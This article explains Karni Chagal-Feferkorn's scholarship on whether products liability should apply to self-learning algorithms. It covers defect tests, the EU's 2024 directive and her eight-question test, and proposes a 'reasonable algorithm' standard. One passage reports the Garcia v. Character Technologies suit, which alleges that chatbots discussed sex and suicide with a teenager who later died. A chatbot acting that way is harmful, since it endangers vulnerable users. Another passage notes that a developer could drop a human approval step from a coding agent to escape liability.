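# Karni Chagal-Feferkorn on when products liability should apply to algorithms

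## What is products liability, and can it reach an algorithm?

A self-learning system is a computer program that draws its own conclusions from records of earlier cases, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Doctors use such systems to help diagnose patients, judges to help decide whom to release on bail before trial, and carmakers to steer vehicles without a driver. Some of the resulting decisions cause harm, as when a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018. Tort law, which decides when people must compensate those they harm, developed around human decisions and fairly simple machines. When a self-learning system makes the harmful decision, it is not obvious whether the company that built it, the person who relied on it, or nobody should pay.

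Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, an Israeli legal scholar, has worked on this question since her doctorate at the University of Haifa, where she wrote her thesis, "The Reasonable Algorithm", under the law professor Niva Elkin-Koren. The Haifa page for her early abstract, *I am an algorithm, not a product*, also lists a master's degree in law from Stanford and a founding partnership in Lexidale, a consultancy that compares laws and regulations across countries. According to the University of Ottawa's archived profile, she held a postdoctoral fellowship in AI and regulation from 2020 to 2022, then a senior research fellowship at Tel Aviv University's Shamgar Center. Her faculty profile at the University of South Florida (USF) shows that she joined in 2025 and is now an assistant professor of instruction in the college of AI and cybersecurity. SSRN, an online archive of research papers, also lists her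 at USF on the page for *How Can I Tell If My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2020).

Products liability is the part of tort law that makes makers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. In *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (2019), Chagal-Feferkorn asks when a self-learning system should stay under that law and when it has become a "thinking algorithm", her name for a system whose features make products liability a poor fit. Products liability might not apply to algorithms at all, because an algorithm may not be a product or because a harmful decision may not be a defect.

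### Fault, defects and the price of safety

Most claims between people are based on negligence, which is liability for failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent, but one who does so after an unforeseeable heart attack probably is not, and the cyclist may then recover nothing from him. Strict liability does not depend on fault. Where it applies, a customer who swallows glass from a soft drink bottle need only prove that the glass was in the bottle and caused the injury, and the bottler cannot avoid liability by showing how carefully it inspects its bottles.

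Courts reached this position slowly. In 1842, in *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English court rejected the claim of a man injured when a mail coach collapsed, because he had no contract with the defendant. That rule left most people injured by factory-made goods without a remedy, since they had usually bought from a shop. In 1916, New York's highest court abandoned the rule for car manufacturers, holding in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* that Buick owed a duty of care to the people who used its vehicles. Strict liability came later, as production grew too complicated for an injured customer to investigate.

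American law now recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as an omitted bolt, and in most states it brings strict liability. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, so every unit shares it. Failure to warn covers hidden dangers and missing instructions. For this kind, courts mostly ask what warnings would have been reasonable, which is close to a negligence test.

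For design defects, courts used to apply the consumer expectations test, under which a product was defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This worked awkwardly for a bystander hit by someone else's lawnmower, who had no expectations of it, and for a buyer, who might lose because the danger was obvious. Most states have moved to the risk-utility test, which finds a design defective if a feasible safer design would have been worth its cost. Suppose a company sells 10,000 saws without a guard that costs $20. If the guards would have prevented $500,000 worth of injuries, the saw is defective, because adding them would have cost only $200,000. If they would have prevented only $50,000 worth, the saw is not defective, and a customer who loses a finger has no claim over the missing guard. The maker has to choose sensibly between designs but does not have to sell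 the safest saw anyone could build. In practice, this brings design cases, too, much closer to negligence again.

Chagal-Feferkorn expects most algorithmic harm to fall under design defect, because an error in code appears in every copy rather than in a single copy that went wrong in production. Two copies of a system that keeps learning after its sale may come to behave differently, but they still share the design that let them learn. Someone suing over an algorithm will therefore usually have to show that its makers could have built a better one at a reasonable price.

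She finds two main purposes behind these rules, compensation and safety. The case for compensation is partly about fairness, since a company that markets goods to the public takes on responsibility for them, and its customers rely on its advertising for information about safety. The manufacturer can also bear the loss more easily. An injury may ruin the victim, while the manufacturer can insure against it or spread the cost over all its customers through a slightly higher price. The argument from safety is that a company that must pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them and, unlike its customers, knows the product and can inspect it.

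The interest in not discouraging innovation weighs against both. If liability is too heavy or too hard to predict, companies may raise prices or keep useful technology off the market. The legal scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, whom Chagal-Feferkorn cites, blame products liability for an enormous rise in the price of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and for the under-vaccination that followed. They also doubt that the law adds much safety where regulators and customers already press manufacturers, and they point to studies in which plaintiffs kept only 37 to 57 percent of what defendants paid out. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky have defended the law against them, mainly by arguing that people hurt by defective goods are owed redress. Chagal-Feferkorn does not try to settle the dispute, but assumes for the sake of discussion that products liability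 does improve safety in general. Her purposive test depends heavily on this assumption, because it sorts systems by whether their features help or hinder these purposes.

### Is information a product?

Algorithms take in and produce information, which American courts have been reluctant to call a product. The best-known example in Chagal-Feferkorn's article is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 federal appeals court case about an encyclopedia of mushrooms that had misled a reader into eating poisonous ones. The judges acknowledged that a book is a tangible object, but they refused to apply products liability to the information inside it. Courts have also tended to exclude professional services from products liability. That is a bigger obstacle than *Winter* for the algorithms she studies, because they do the work of doctors and lawyers.

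In cases against the chart publisher Jeppesen in the 1980s, other courts did treat aeronautical charts as products and allowed claims over errors in them. One reason was that Jeppesen mass-produced the charts. A California court relied instead on the danger that a mistake in a chart creates. Neither point separates a chart from a mushroom guide very well, because publishers mass-produce guides too and a mistake in one can kill. The more convincing difference is that a pilot follows a chart much as he follows an instrument on the panel, whereas the reader of a book makes up his own mind about what it says.

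Chagal-Feferkorn draws three considerations from cases in which courts treated information as a product: whether it was built into a physical object, whether the seller mass-marketed it, and whether errors in it were dangerous. Thinking algorithms often meet all three, since they run on phones and computers, sell in large numbers, and can make deadly mistakes. She concludes that courts are very likely, at least at first sight, to treat them as products. The physical-object consideration is the weakest part of this argument, because many programs now run on a distant server and reach the user through a browser. It would be strange if a victim's rights depended on where the company kept its computers.

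European legislators have since removed that difficulty. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, includes software in its definition of a product. The law opens with explanatory paragraphs called recitals. In the Council's text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), these expressly include AI systems and treat software as a product whether it is stored on a device or in the cloud. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

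The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive, which the new one replaces, continues to govern products marketed before 9 December. The new directive originally covered only products marketed after 9 December, so neither law would have applied to products first sold on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed the date in May. Software already on sale stays under the old directive, though perhaps not permanently. According to the recitals, if continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the law should treat the modified system as newly marketed at that moment.

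The objection about information still applies in Europe, but more narrowly. The recitals exclude the content of digital files such as e-books, so an electronic mushroom guide would still fall outside the law. But a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, the modern counterpart of the aeronautical chart, is covered as a component of the product if the manufacturer controls it.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, which matters for the range of systems Chagal-Feferkorn has in mind. It compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss of data they do not use professionally. A patient injured by a diagnostic program could claim, but a litigant who lost a case on a legal program's advice could not, because pure economic loss does not by itself give rise to a claim. In a 2026 interview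 with John Dudley for *Laws must keep up with fast-moving AI*, Chagal-Feferkorn described the European approach as treating AI the way courts would treat a coffee machine, for specific types of harm and use. She was more hesitant in her own description of AI, saying that it is not a person, but neither is it a product that "acts" exactly as directed.

American courts are deciding this question case by case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of conversation with chatbots on the Character A.I. app. The defendants argued that the app was a service. Florida's case law has no fixed definition of a product. Before extending strict liability to something new, the state's supreme court looks to the purpose of strict liability and to decisions elsewhere,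 an approach close in spirit to Chagal-Feferkorn's own. Decisions elsewhere were divided. A California state court had found Facebook more like a service in 2023, while a federal court in the same state had found that alleged defects in how several social media platforms worked could support a products liability claim. The Florida judge also drew on a case about a driver allegedly distracted by the Lyft app. In that case, a state court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed.

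The court drew the same distinction. The mother complained about what the chatbots had written about sex and suicide, but also about the app's design. She said the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and did not let users report problems or exclude indecent content. The court held that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

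This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the judge took the mother's allegations as true and decided only that the claims could go forward. Bloomberg Law, in *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), called the case novel on what counts as a design defect in consumer AI. A sceptical post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope, or that such suits might instead overrun the AI industry. Chagal-Feferkorn told Dudley that some AI harms may deserve lenient treatment for the sake of innovation, but that when the victims are children, everything points toward stricter intervention.

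The line between an app and its ideas is easier to draw for a missing age check than for the systems at the centre of her article. When a program recommends the wrong dose of radiation, the harm comes from the recommendation itself. Lawyers will disagree about whether that recommendation is the output of badly designed software or information, like the entry on a poisonous mushroom. Chagal-Feferkorn's prediction seems likely to hold for software that steers a car or fires a radiation beam, but less likely, at least in the United States, for software that only advises a person who then acts.

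### Harm without a defect

Even if every algorithm were a product, a victim would still have to prove a defect, and Chagal-Feferkorn uses a medical example to show why there may not be one. In her example, a system has diagnosed a disease with complete certainty. The disease clears up by itself in 99 patients out of 100, but the hundredth will die without treatment, and no one can tell from the data in advance which patient that is. Treatment has serious side effects. She puts the harm of a death at 100 units and the harm of unnecessary treatment at 10.

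If the system treats everybody, 99 patients suffer side effects for no benefit, and the total harm is 99 × 10 = 990. (Her sum leaves out the harm to the one patient who needed treatment, which she puts at 20. Counting it would raise the total to 1,010.) If the system treats nobody, one patient dies, and the total is 1 × 100 = 100. Treating nobody does far less harm, and with the omitted harm counted it would remain the better policy until more than one patient in nine would die without treatment. Still, one patient in every hundred dies under this policy. That patient's family can point to a decision that proved fatal, even though the system did what its makers and most of its patients would have wanted.

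In a more extreme variation, one option carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe with a harm of 100, and the other a 99 percent chance of a scratch with a harm of 1. Over a hundred cases, the expected harm is 100 from the catastrophe and 99 from the scratches, so a well-made system will choose the scratches. It will then cause some harm in almost every case without being defective.

Chagal-Feferkorn doesn't think this takes self-learning systems out of products liability altogether. They can have ordinary defects too. If the medical program had treated everyone, causing ten times the harm, or had ignored available critical information when calculating its probabilities, we would probably call that a defect. Familiar products also hurt people without being defective, which is why the law requires proof of a defect. A worn tyre can burst and kill someone, but the victim has no case if the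 manufacturer properly warned when to replace it.

These replies are sound as far as they go, and the risk-utility test helps show where the dispute would lie. Suppose her example also included a blood test that identifies the patient in danger, at a burden of half a unit per person tested. Testing a hundred people would impose a burden of 50, and treating the one who needs it would add 20. The total of 70 is lower than the 100 that comes from treating nobody. A program without the test would then have a feasible, safer alternative that justifies its burden, and the same death that was nobody's fault would become evidence of a design defect. The family's lawyers would therefore look for the missing blood test rather than argue about the decision in their relative's case, and they would need experts to find it.

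European law makes that search easier. It defines a defect as a lack of the safety that a person is entitled to expect, which is closer to the older American test than to a weighing of costs, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. These rules do not clearly help the hundredth patient. The makers knew that one case in a hundred would end in death, so the death was not unexpected behaviour. The rules do not yet apply, so no court can have decided under them whether the public is entitled to expect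 more than the best available odds.

Chagal-Feferkorn concedes to her opponents that a system that acts on probabilities is bound to hurt somebody even if it has no defect, whereas an ordinary product without a defect need not. For harm of this kind, a lawsuit over defects is a slow and expensive way to learn that there was none, and she accepts that a regime that starts by assuming there was no defect might be more efficient. She claims only that products liability remains relevant to these systems, and leaves open how well it suits any particular one.

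## When should an algorithm stop being treated as a product?

By 2019, several legal scholars wanted to take advanced systems out of products liability. Some proposed that courts hold medical software to the standard of a doctor, or driverless cars to that of a careful driver. In 2017 the European Parliament had gone further, suggesting a new legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chagal-Feferkorn saw that these proposals left unclear which systems they should cover. Injured passengers had long brought products liability claims over aircraft autopilots, so it was not obvious why driverless cars should be treated differently.

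### The trouble with autonomy

The usual answer was autonomy, meaning roughly how far a system can act without people. Chagal-Feferkorn does not think a machine needs special legal rules just because it adjusts itself to its surroundings. Machines have done this for centuries. Some windmills poured more grain onto the millstones as the wind rose, because a stronger wind knocked the grain hopper more often.

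People who measure autonomy also disagree about what to measure. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's scale has ten levels and measures how much of a decision people hand over to a computer. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. SAE International, which sets standards for the car industry, uses six levels, 0 to 5, to rate how much of the driving a car can do and under what conditions. The US Air Force's research laboratory has a third scale, which starts with remotely piloted vehicles.

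The same device can also score differently on a scale without any change in its technology. A driver near home uses a satellite navigator as an occasional aid, but in an unfamiliar city she may follow it without question. A military drone may gather information about targets without human help but still need a person's permission to fire, so its score depends on the stage of the decision being assessed.

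A court could combine all these measurements, but it would have to choose weights for each type of product, and many systems would score somewhere in the middle. Chagal-Feferkorn's more serious objection is that even with a clear score, a court might know that a system is highly autonomous but not whether products liability would make it safer or help the people it injures. Her example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which hardly needs its own branch of tort law even though it passes several of the proposed tests. It replaces a person, chooses its own direction and arguably cleans better than a human.

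### What the maker can foresee and control

Her purposive test starts instead from the purposes of products liability. A feature that helps the law serve those purposes counts towards keeping the system under products liability, while a feature that hinders this counts towards classifying the system as a thinking algorithm.

Most of her analysis concerns safety. A company can make a machine safer only so far as it can foresee what the machine will do and control it at a tolerable cost. The maker of a coffee machine has few dangers to check, but the maker of a "robo-doctor", her imagined replacement for a human physician, would have to prepare for countless combinations of symptoms and medical histories, faulty readings from other devices, and research that changes daily. Experts often disagree about treatment, so someone could always blame the maker for not choosing the option another expert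 preferred. A robo-doctor that checked for every rare disease might also be too slow to use.

To find where foresight and control end, she uses the OODA loop, the military strategist John Boyd's model of decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. She applies it to two pairs of systems. The first pair is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, and a future machine that would learn from earlier cases and work out a dose for each patient. The Therac-25 gave six patients in the United States and Canada overdoses between 1985 and 1987, three of them fatal. One of its bugs made it miss changes that the operator entered during the eight seconds it took to set its magnets. The second pair is an ordinary GPS navigator and Waze, an app that plans routes from other drivers' live reports.

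At the observing stage, the Therac-25 had only the information that its operator gave it. The self-learning machine might collect more on its own. Its makers might not know which journals it would consult, what they would contain, or that it would start recording the day of the week on which earlier patients left hospital. The contrast is less one-sided between GPS and Waze. A GPS maker supplies the maps and so knows what is in them, but not which roads have closed since. Waze relies on reports from millions of users, some of whom may report false traffic jams to keep cars off their own street, but it picks up a closed road soon after drivers report it.

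Orienting means making sense of the information. Heavy calculation does not in itself reduce a maker's control. If the maker has fixed how much a patient's age should count, it can foresee the effect of age even if nobody could do the sums by hand. It loses that control when the machine learns from past cases how much an allergy or a controversial new study should matter. Waze is fairly predictable at this stage. It may give more weight to 300 reports of a jam on a quiet country road than to two from a busy junction, but its makers chose that rule in advance.

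Deciding is harder than it looks, as her example of two radiation doses makes clear. One dose succeeds 90 percent of the time and causes a loss of 3,000 units when it fails. The other succeeds only 80 percent of the time, but its failures cost 1,000 units. The expected losses are:

- first dose: 10% × 3,000 = 300
- second dose: 20% × 1,000 = 200

On these figures the second dose is better, although it fails twice as often. Some patients might still prefer the first dose for its higher chance of success, particularly when the units stand for pain rather than money. The machine's estimates may also be uncertain. In her example, the confidence level is 95 percent for the first dose's estimates and only 70 percent for the second's. If the loss per failure stays at 1,000, the second dose is still better unless its true failure rate exceeds 30 percent, so a careful designer would want to know how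 likely an error of that size is.

The maker could keep control by programming the machine to call a doctor whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. In a trauma unit, though, the patient might die waiting, and if the machine already does better than doctors, handing decisions to them will tend to make results worse. A maker therefore has good reasons to give up control over some of the most dangerous decisions. Waze cannot wait for a person either, but its makers can program it to avoid a doubtful road, even if the trip takes longer. The radiation machine often has no such harmless option.

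The acting stage gives little reason to stop treating an algorithm as a product. A surgical robot that carries out movements someone else has chosen does not learn at that stage, and unless it has a bug, its maker knows what it will do.

Chagal-Feferkorn adds a consideration that does not depend on foresight, which is whether a company can count a system's failures. If it can, it can try another design and count again, improving the system without fully understanding it. Crashes per mile are easy to count. With a program that advises on bail, officials can count the people who broke their conditions after release, but not the people who stayed in jail and would have met their conditions if released.

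### Innovation and compensation

Unpredictability may also slow innovation, because a company that cannot foresee what its system will do has more reason to fear lawsuits. That fear may lead it to delay the product or even make it worse. To protect itself, the maker of the radiation machine could select all the machine's data and set the weights by hand. This would make the machine more predictable, but it might then treat patients no better than older machines do. Chagal-Feferkorn worries about this most where a system already outperforms people, because the public then loses the most from delay.

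An algorithm's unpredictability can make products liability both more necessary and less effective for compensating victims. Insurers are wary of new products with no accident record, and Chagal-Feferkorn argues that victims need products liability more where insurance is scarce. This effect fades as records build up, though that could take many years for medical systems whose harm appears late. Products liability is less effective when expert witnesses are expensive, because American lawyers usually take these cases for a share of the winnings and turn down those that would cost too much to prove. Someone whose hair gets caught in a robot vacuum needs a programming expert, while a patient harmed by a robo-doctor probably needs both a programmer and a physician to answer the maker's own experts. Because the patient's case costs more to prove, fewer such victims will find a lawyer.

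The insurance half of this argument is weaker. The insurers Chagal-Feferkorn describes worry about claims against the manufacturer. If they refuse to cover the manufacturer, a victim may have more need of a claim against it, but a small manufacturer may also be unable to pay.

### Eight questions

Chagal-Feferkorn then turns the analysis into a table of eight questions. A plus sign marks a feature that makes products liability a poorer fit, and a question mark means the answer is unclear or depends on the case.

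| Question | Roomba | Autopilot | Autonomous vehicle | Robo-doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates not measurable? | – | – | – | – |
| Responsible for more than two OODA stages? | – | – | + | + |
| Independently selects the type of information to collect? | – | – | ? | + |
| Independently selects its sources? | – | – | – | + |
| Sources of information dynamic? | – | – | – | + |
| Replaces professionals in complex fields? | – | ? | ? | + |
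| Life-and-death decisions? | – | + | + | + |
| Real-time decisions required? | – | + | + | ? |
| **Total** | **none** | **2 and one ?** | **3 and two ?** | **6 and one ?** |

The Roomba collects a few set kinds of information and interprets them in fixed ways. Some of its turns are random, but it can safely stop and wait for a person. An autopilot also works from set measurements, such as altitude and wind speed, but it makes urgent decisions that lives depend on. The autonomous vehicle gets its extra plus because it meets obstacles that nobody listed in advance and has taught itself to interpret them. Its question mark for replacing professionals is odd, since Chagal-Feferkorn's only comment is that every driver is familiar with what the car does. The robo-doctor's question mark is easier to understand, because it has to decide quickly in an emergency but not at an annual check-up.

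Chagal-Feferkorn acknowledges that other people may fill in the table differently. The fewer plus signs a system has, the stronger the case for leaving it under products liability, but the count does not settle the matter. She also does not compare products liability with other legal regimes in the article. Even a full column of plus signs would show only that products liability works badly for that system, and another regime might work worse.

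### Testing the test

Published criticism of the table itself is hard to find. The objections in this part come from working through the table, not from a named critic.

The table has no cut-off and gives its eight rows no weights, so a decision that could kill someone counts the same as a need for fresh information. Three of the rows also overlap, because a system that selects its own types and sources of information is already doing much of the observing counted in the OODA row. The best reply is that Chagal-Feferkorn never meant the table to work as a formula. She promised "rules of thumb" in an early outline of her project, under the name Chagal, and judges weigh unranked factors in other areas of law. But if judges have to weigh the rows, the table loses some of the simplicity that was supposed to make it better than an autonomy score.

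That matters most for the autonomous vehicle, which was half of the puzzle she began with and lands in the middle of the scale, where she says autonomy scores are useless. The car has only one more plus sign than the autopilot, and depending on how the question marks are resolved, the count could be five to two or three each. Waze, her example of a sophisticated system, is not in the table. It would get two plus signs, because she says its success is almost impossible to measure and it must decide in real time. Its changing sources might add a third, though she does not give the car one for changing roads. Waze scores low partly because the table leaves out features she identified earlier, including information from crowds of users and success rates above those of people. Still, a middling result here is more useful than a middling autonomy score, because each plus sign comes with a reason.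 A court that doubts whether a car learns to interpret what it sees can ask for evidence on that point.

A weaker objection is that the OODA question brings autonomy back in, since her critique of autonomy had treated the loop as one of autonomy's many dimensions. But she uses the loop to find out what a maker can control, and most of her other questions have little to do with independence. The objection does point to a real disagreement with Ryan Abbott, a law professor who would also hold some systems to a human standard but expressly rejects predictability as the dividing line. He asks whether a machine works out for itself how to complete its task. Chagal-Feferkorn notes his view in a footnote but does not answer it at length, although her account of safety relies on predictability throughout.

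The row about life and death is harder to defend. A plus there counts towards taking a system out of products liability, so that law would be less likely to apply to the machines most able to kill. Her reason is that extra caution can itself cause deaths. This is persuasive for a trauma unit, where any delay is dangerous, but less so for a car, which can often slow down when the right action is unclear.

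An AI agent of 2026 can be scored the same way, though this scoring is not hers. Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to repair its payment system. The agent chooses which files to read, searches the web for documentation, writes a fix and installs it. It earns one plus each for handling more than two stages, selecting its types of information, selecting its sources, relying on documentation that keeps changing, and replacing a software engineer. It earns no others, because the shop can count failed payments, nobody's life is at stake, and the agent can stop and ask. Its total of five is higher than the car's three, although a mistake would probably cost only money. If a hospital has the same agent repair its drug pumps during an emergency, the total rises to seven. A general-purpose agent therefore has no single score, and a court would have to assess the particular use.

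The agent also shows a problem with incentives, because a developer could strengthen its case for escaping products liability by giving its system more freedom. If the agent's developer makes it wait for a person to approve each fix, that person arguably takes over the deciding and acting, and the shop's total falls from five pluses to four. Removing this safeguard brings the total back to five.

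Chagal-Feferkorn has a partial answer, because a thinking algorithm would still fall under some other regime, though she leaves open whether its maker would be liable there. Removing the approval step is also a design choice, which a victim could challenge under the risk-utility test while the agent remains a product. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) sets out questions for courts deciding whether an AI system's behaviour was reasonably foreseeable, including whether unpredictable behaviour could lead to serious harm in the use at hand and whether a person can override the system. A court asking such questions could count the missing safeguard against the developer. That would be a sensible addition to her test, which considers how much freedom an algorithm has but not whether its maker had a good reason to grant it.

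### Who is best placed to prevent the harm?

Some scholars oppose the wider idea and want to keep AI under products liability. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, rejects the view that learning systems are too changeable for it, and compares them with medicines. Many of a drug's risks emerge only after clinical trials, when a larger and more varied population takes it. Lawsuits then push the manufacturer to disclose what it has learned. For systems that users help to shape, Sharkey would have courts look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In a 2019 case about asbestos parts added to ships' equipment after its sale, the US Supreme Court's majority and dissent both reasoned this way, but disagreed about whether the maker of the equipment or the maker of the parts was better placed to warn people.

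Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, gives a reason to expect that it will often point to the developer. A company that builds an AI system may fail to foresee what the system does, but it still knows more than its customers and can do more to avoid harm. Chagal-Feferkorn finds that the maker of a self-learning radiation machine has less control than the maker of an ordinary one. Tschider compares the developer with the people who use its system instead, and the developer has more control than they do, while the patient being treated has almost none.

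Chagal-Feferkorn could reply that even the party best placed to prevent injuries may be unable to prevent many of them, so liability would mostly raise prices. This reply has some merit, but the risk-utility test already spares a maker from liability if it had no worthwhile alternative. Her stronger argument is that determining in court whether there was one is expensive.

Her method can also support applying products liability to AI. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, likewise argues that courts should decide what counts as a product by looking to the principles behind the law, and on that basis it treats AI as a product. Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would keep Australia's product rules for AI but rebuild the test for a defect.

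Tschider largely agrees with Chagal-Feferkorn about the cost of lawsuits. Victims often lack the information to propose a safer design, and experts add time and expense. Tschider would make early proof easier, for instance by letting victims rely on circumstantial evidence until they can obtain the company's records. If courts did this, the plus for replacing professionals would carry less weight, because Chagal-Feferkorn includes that row to account for how expensive such cases are to prove.

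## How could a court tell whether an algorithm was reasonable?

If products liability doesn't apply to a system, some other rule must. Chagal-Feferkorn had proposed one in *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018), a year before she published her purposive test. Courts would judge an algorithm's harmful decision much as they judge a person's, by asking whether it was reasonable. *How Can I Tell If My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, which she drafted in 2020 and published in 2021, addresses how a court could do this in practice.

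### The same mistake under two laws

People and algorithms now do some of the same jobs and can cause the same harm. Human drivers and driverless cars can both cause a crash, and a physician or a program can give a patient the wrong diagnosis. But the law has traditionally treated algorithms as mere tools in human hands, so it handles their mistakes very differently from human ones. A victim's rights therefore depend on whether a person or an algorithm made the mistake. Chagal-Feferkorn considers such results anomalous and proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard, similar to the reasonable person and reasonable professional standards that courts apply to people.

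To illustrate the anomaly, suppose two patients have the same small tumour, which shows up as a shadow on a chest scan. A radiologist reads one scan, a program reads the other, and both miss the shadow. The first patient sues the radiologist for negligence and wins if a competent radiologist would have seen it. The second patient sues the program's maker and will usually have to show that a safer design was feasible and worth its cost. She may lose even if every radiologist in the hospital would have spotted her tumour. Conversely, if the shadow was too faint for any radiologist to see, but a cheap change to the software would have revealed it, only the second patient has a good case.

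The proposal covers algorithms that replace human discretion, especially professional judgment, so a pocket calculator would not qualify. Chagal-Feferkorn does not distinguish between a robot and a program without a body, because she is interested in how the system reaches its decision.

Ryan Abbott, the law professor who rejected predictability as the dividing line, is mainly concerned with safety. Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that holding machines to strict liability but people only to negligence discourages companies from replacing people, even when machines would cause fewer accidents. He cites a figure that human error plays a part in 94 percent of car crashes, so a delay in adopting safer cars could lead to many deaths.

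The contrast is smaller than Abbott suggests, because the risk-utility test already makes most American design cases similar to negligence cases. The main difference between the two patients is that one has to criticise a decision and the other a design. A defender of products liability might also see no anomaly, since a company can spread a loss over thousands of customers and an individual cannot. But doctors and drivers usually carry liability insurance, which spreads their losses too.

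Which law applies matters more as machines take over more work. Many past crashes involved both a fault in the car and a speeding or careless driver. Chagal-Feferkorn cites the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who points out that in a driverless car the machine makes most or all of the decisions on the road. Any defect in it will therefore play a larger part in the crashes that remain.

### Can a program be careless?

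Reasonableness is a standard for people, and calling a program careless may seem meaningless. When Chagal-Feferkorn wrote her 2018 article, the few writers who had mentioned applying negligence to machines had mostly dismissed the idea. Others were already comparing machines with people, and she later collected several examples. The lawyer Jessica Allain likened IBM's Watson, a system that advised on medical treatment, to a consulting physician, while Jason Chung and Amanda Zink likened it to a medical student. Other writers proposed treating autonomous systems like agents, employees or even children, for whose mistakes the law sometimes holds someone else responsible.

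Courts judge a defendant's conduct against that of a reasonable person, even if he did his best. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that a man who is born hasty and awkward causes his neighbours as much trouble as one who is careless, and the law holds him to the ordinary standard. If a court can disregard a defendant's natural limitations, it can also assess a decision by an algorithm, which has no character.

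A finding of negligence normally means that someone wronged the victim, and that meaning is still lost when the finding concerns an algorithm. The loss is serious for scholars such as Goldberg and Zipursky, who see tort law as a way for people to obtain redress for wrongs. It matters less to Chagal-Feferkorn, who wants a standard that promotes safety and compensates victims without discouraging useful technology. She concludes that reasonableness is generally compatible with self-learning systems, and she proposes a standard meant for practical use that accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions.

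Those differences can make an algorithm better or worse than a person at the same task. Abbott notes that a medical computer can recall the whole medical literature, learn from millions of patients and never get tired. It may also overlook something that any person would notice. A court that applied the human standard unchanged could therefore be too lenient, for instance by excusing a program for failing to recall a journal article because a busy doctor might have forgotten it.

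Reasonableness suits these systems in one important respect. Their decisions rest on probabilities, so a sensible decision may still turn out badly. Negligence law already allows for this by judging a decision on what the defendant knew or should have known when making it. American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its pier. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

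B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose the program that read the second patient's scan put the chance of a tumour at 2 percent. Another scan would have cost $1,000, and missing a tumour would cause a loss of $500,000. The expected loss from skipping it was 2% × $500,000 = $10,000, ten times the cost of the scan. Sending her home was therefore unreasonable, even though 98 in 100 such patients would have no tumour. The program's records may make this easier to prove than with a doctor, who would have to remember how sure she had been.

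The calculation is the same as for the missing saw guards, except that it applies to a single decision instead of a whole design. It would not help the family of the hundredth patient, because leaving him untreated was reasonable given the figures.

### Is the developer's care the real question?

Now suppose the program had put the chance of a tumour at 1 in 100,000. The expected loss would then have been only $5, too little to justify the cost of a second scan. But the estimate was badly wrong. To find out why, a court would have to look at what the program's developers did, including which scans they trained it on and how they tested it. Asking whether the algorithm was reasonable could then seem unnecessary, since the court could just ask whether the developers took enough care.

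Other writers do consider the conduct of the people involved. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi considers whether people who build AI models should be held to a professional standard of care. The Lawfare article also discusses negligence claims against users who carelessly use a ready-trained system. Courts already have a standard for such claims, which by default is reasonable care. A jury usually decides what is reasonable, but a statute can define unreasonable conduct in advance, as traffic laws do. In special circumstances, the law may require the utmost care, or only that people avoid gross negligence.

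Judging the developer and judging the algorithm can produce different results, because a careful company may still sell a program that makes a foolish decision. The patient gets nothing if only the company's care matters, but if the court judges the decision, she may win by calling a radiologist to testify that the shadow was obvious. Unlike in a design defect claim, she would not need to pay experts to reconstruct years of engineering. The company would have to pay even though it had not been careless, which from its perspective is much like strict liability for bad decisions. Employers already face similar liability, since they generally have to pay for their employees' careless mistakes at work even if they chose and trained them well.

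Someone has to pay, since an algorithm has no money of its own. Abbott would make suppliers responsible, including manufacturers and retailers. The European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons would have allowed robots themselves to pay, for instance through a compulsory insurance scheme. Charging the supplier makes sense when a program reads scans by itself, but less so when a hospital has used the program on patients it was never meant for, because the supplier could then reasonably argue that the hospital was at fault.

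### Decisions that nobody can check

Many self-learning systems reach conclusions in ways that even experts cannot follow. A court can still judge whether a program was reasonable in missing a tumour, because radiologists can look at the old scan and say whether they would have seen it. Courts judge human decisions in the same way, without tracing the mental processes behind them.

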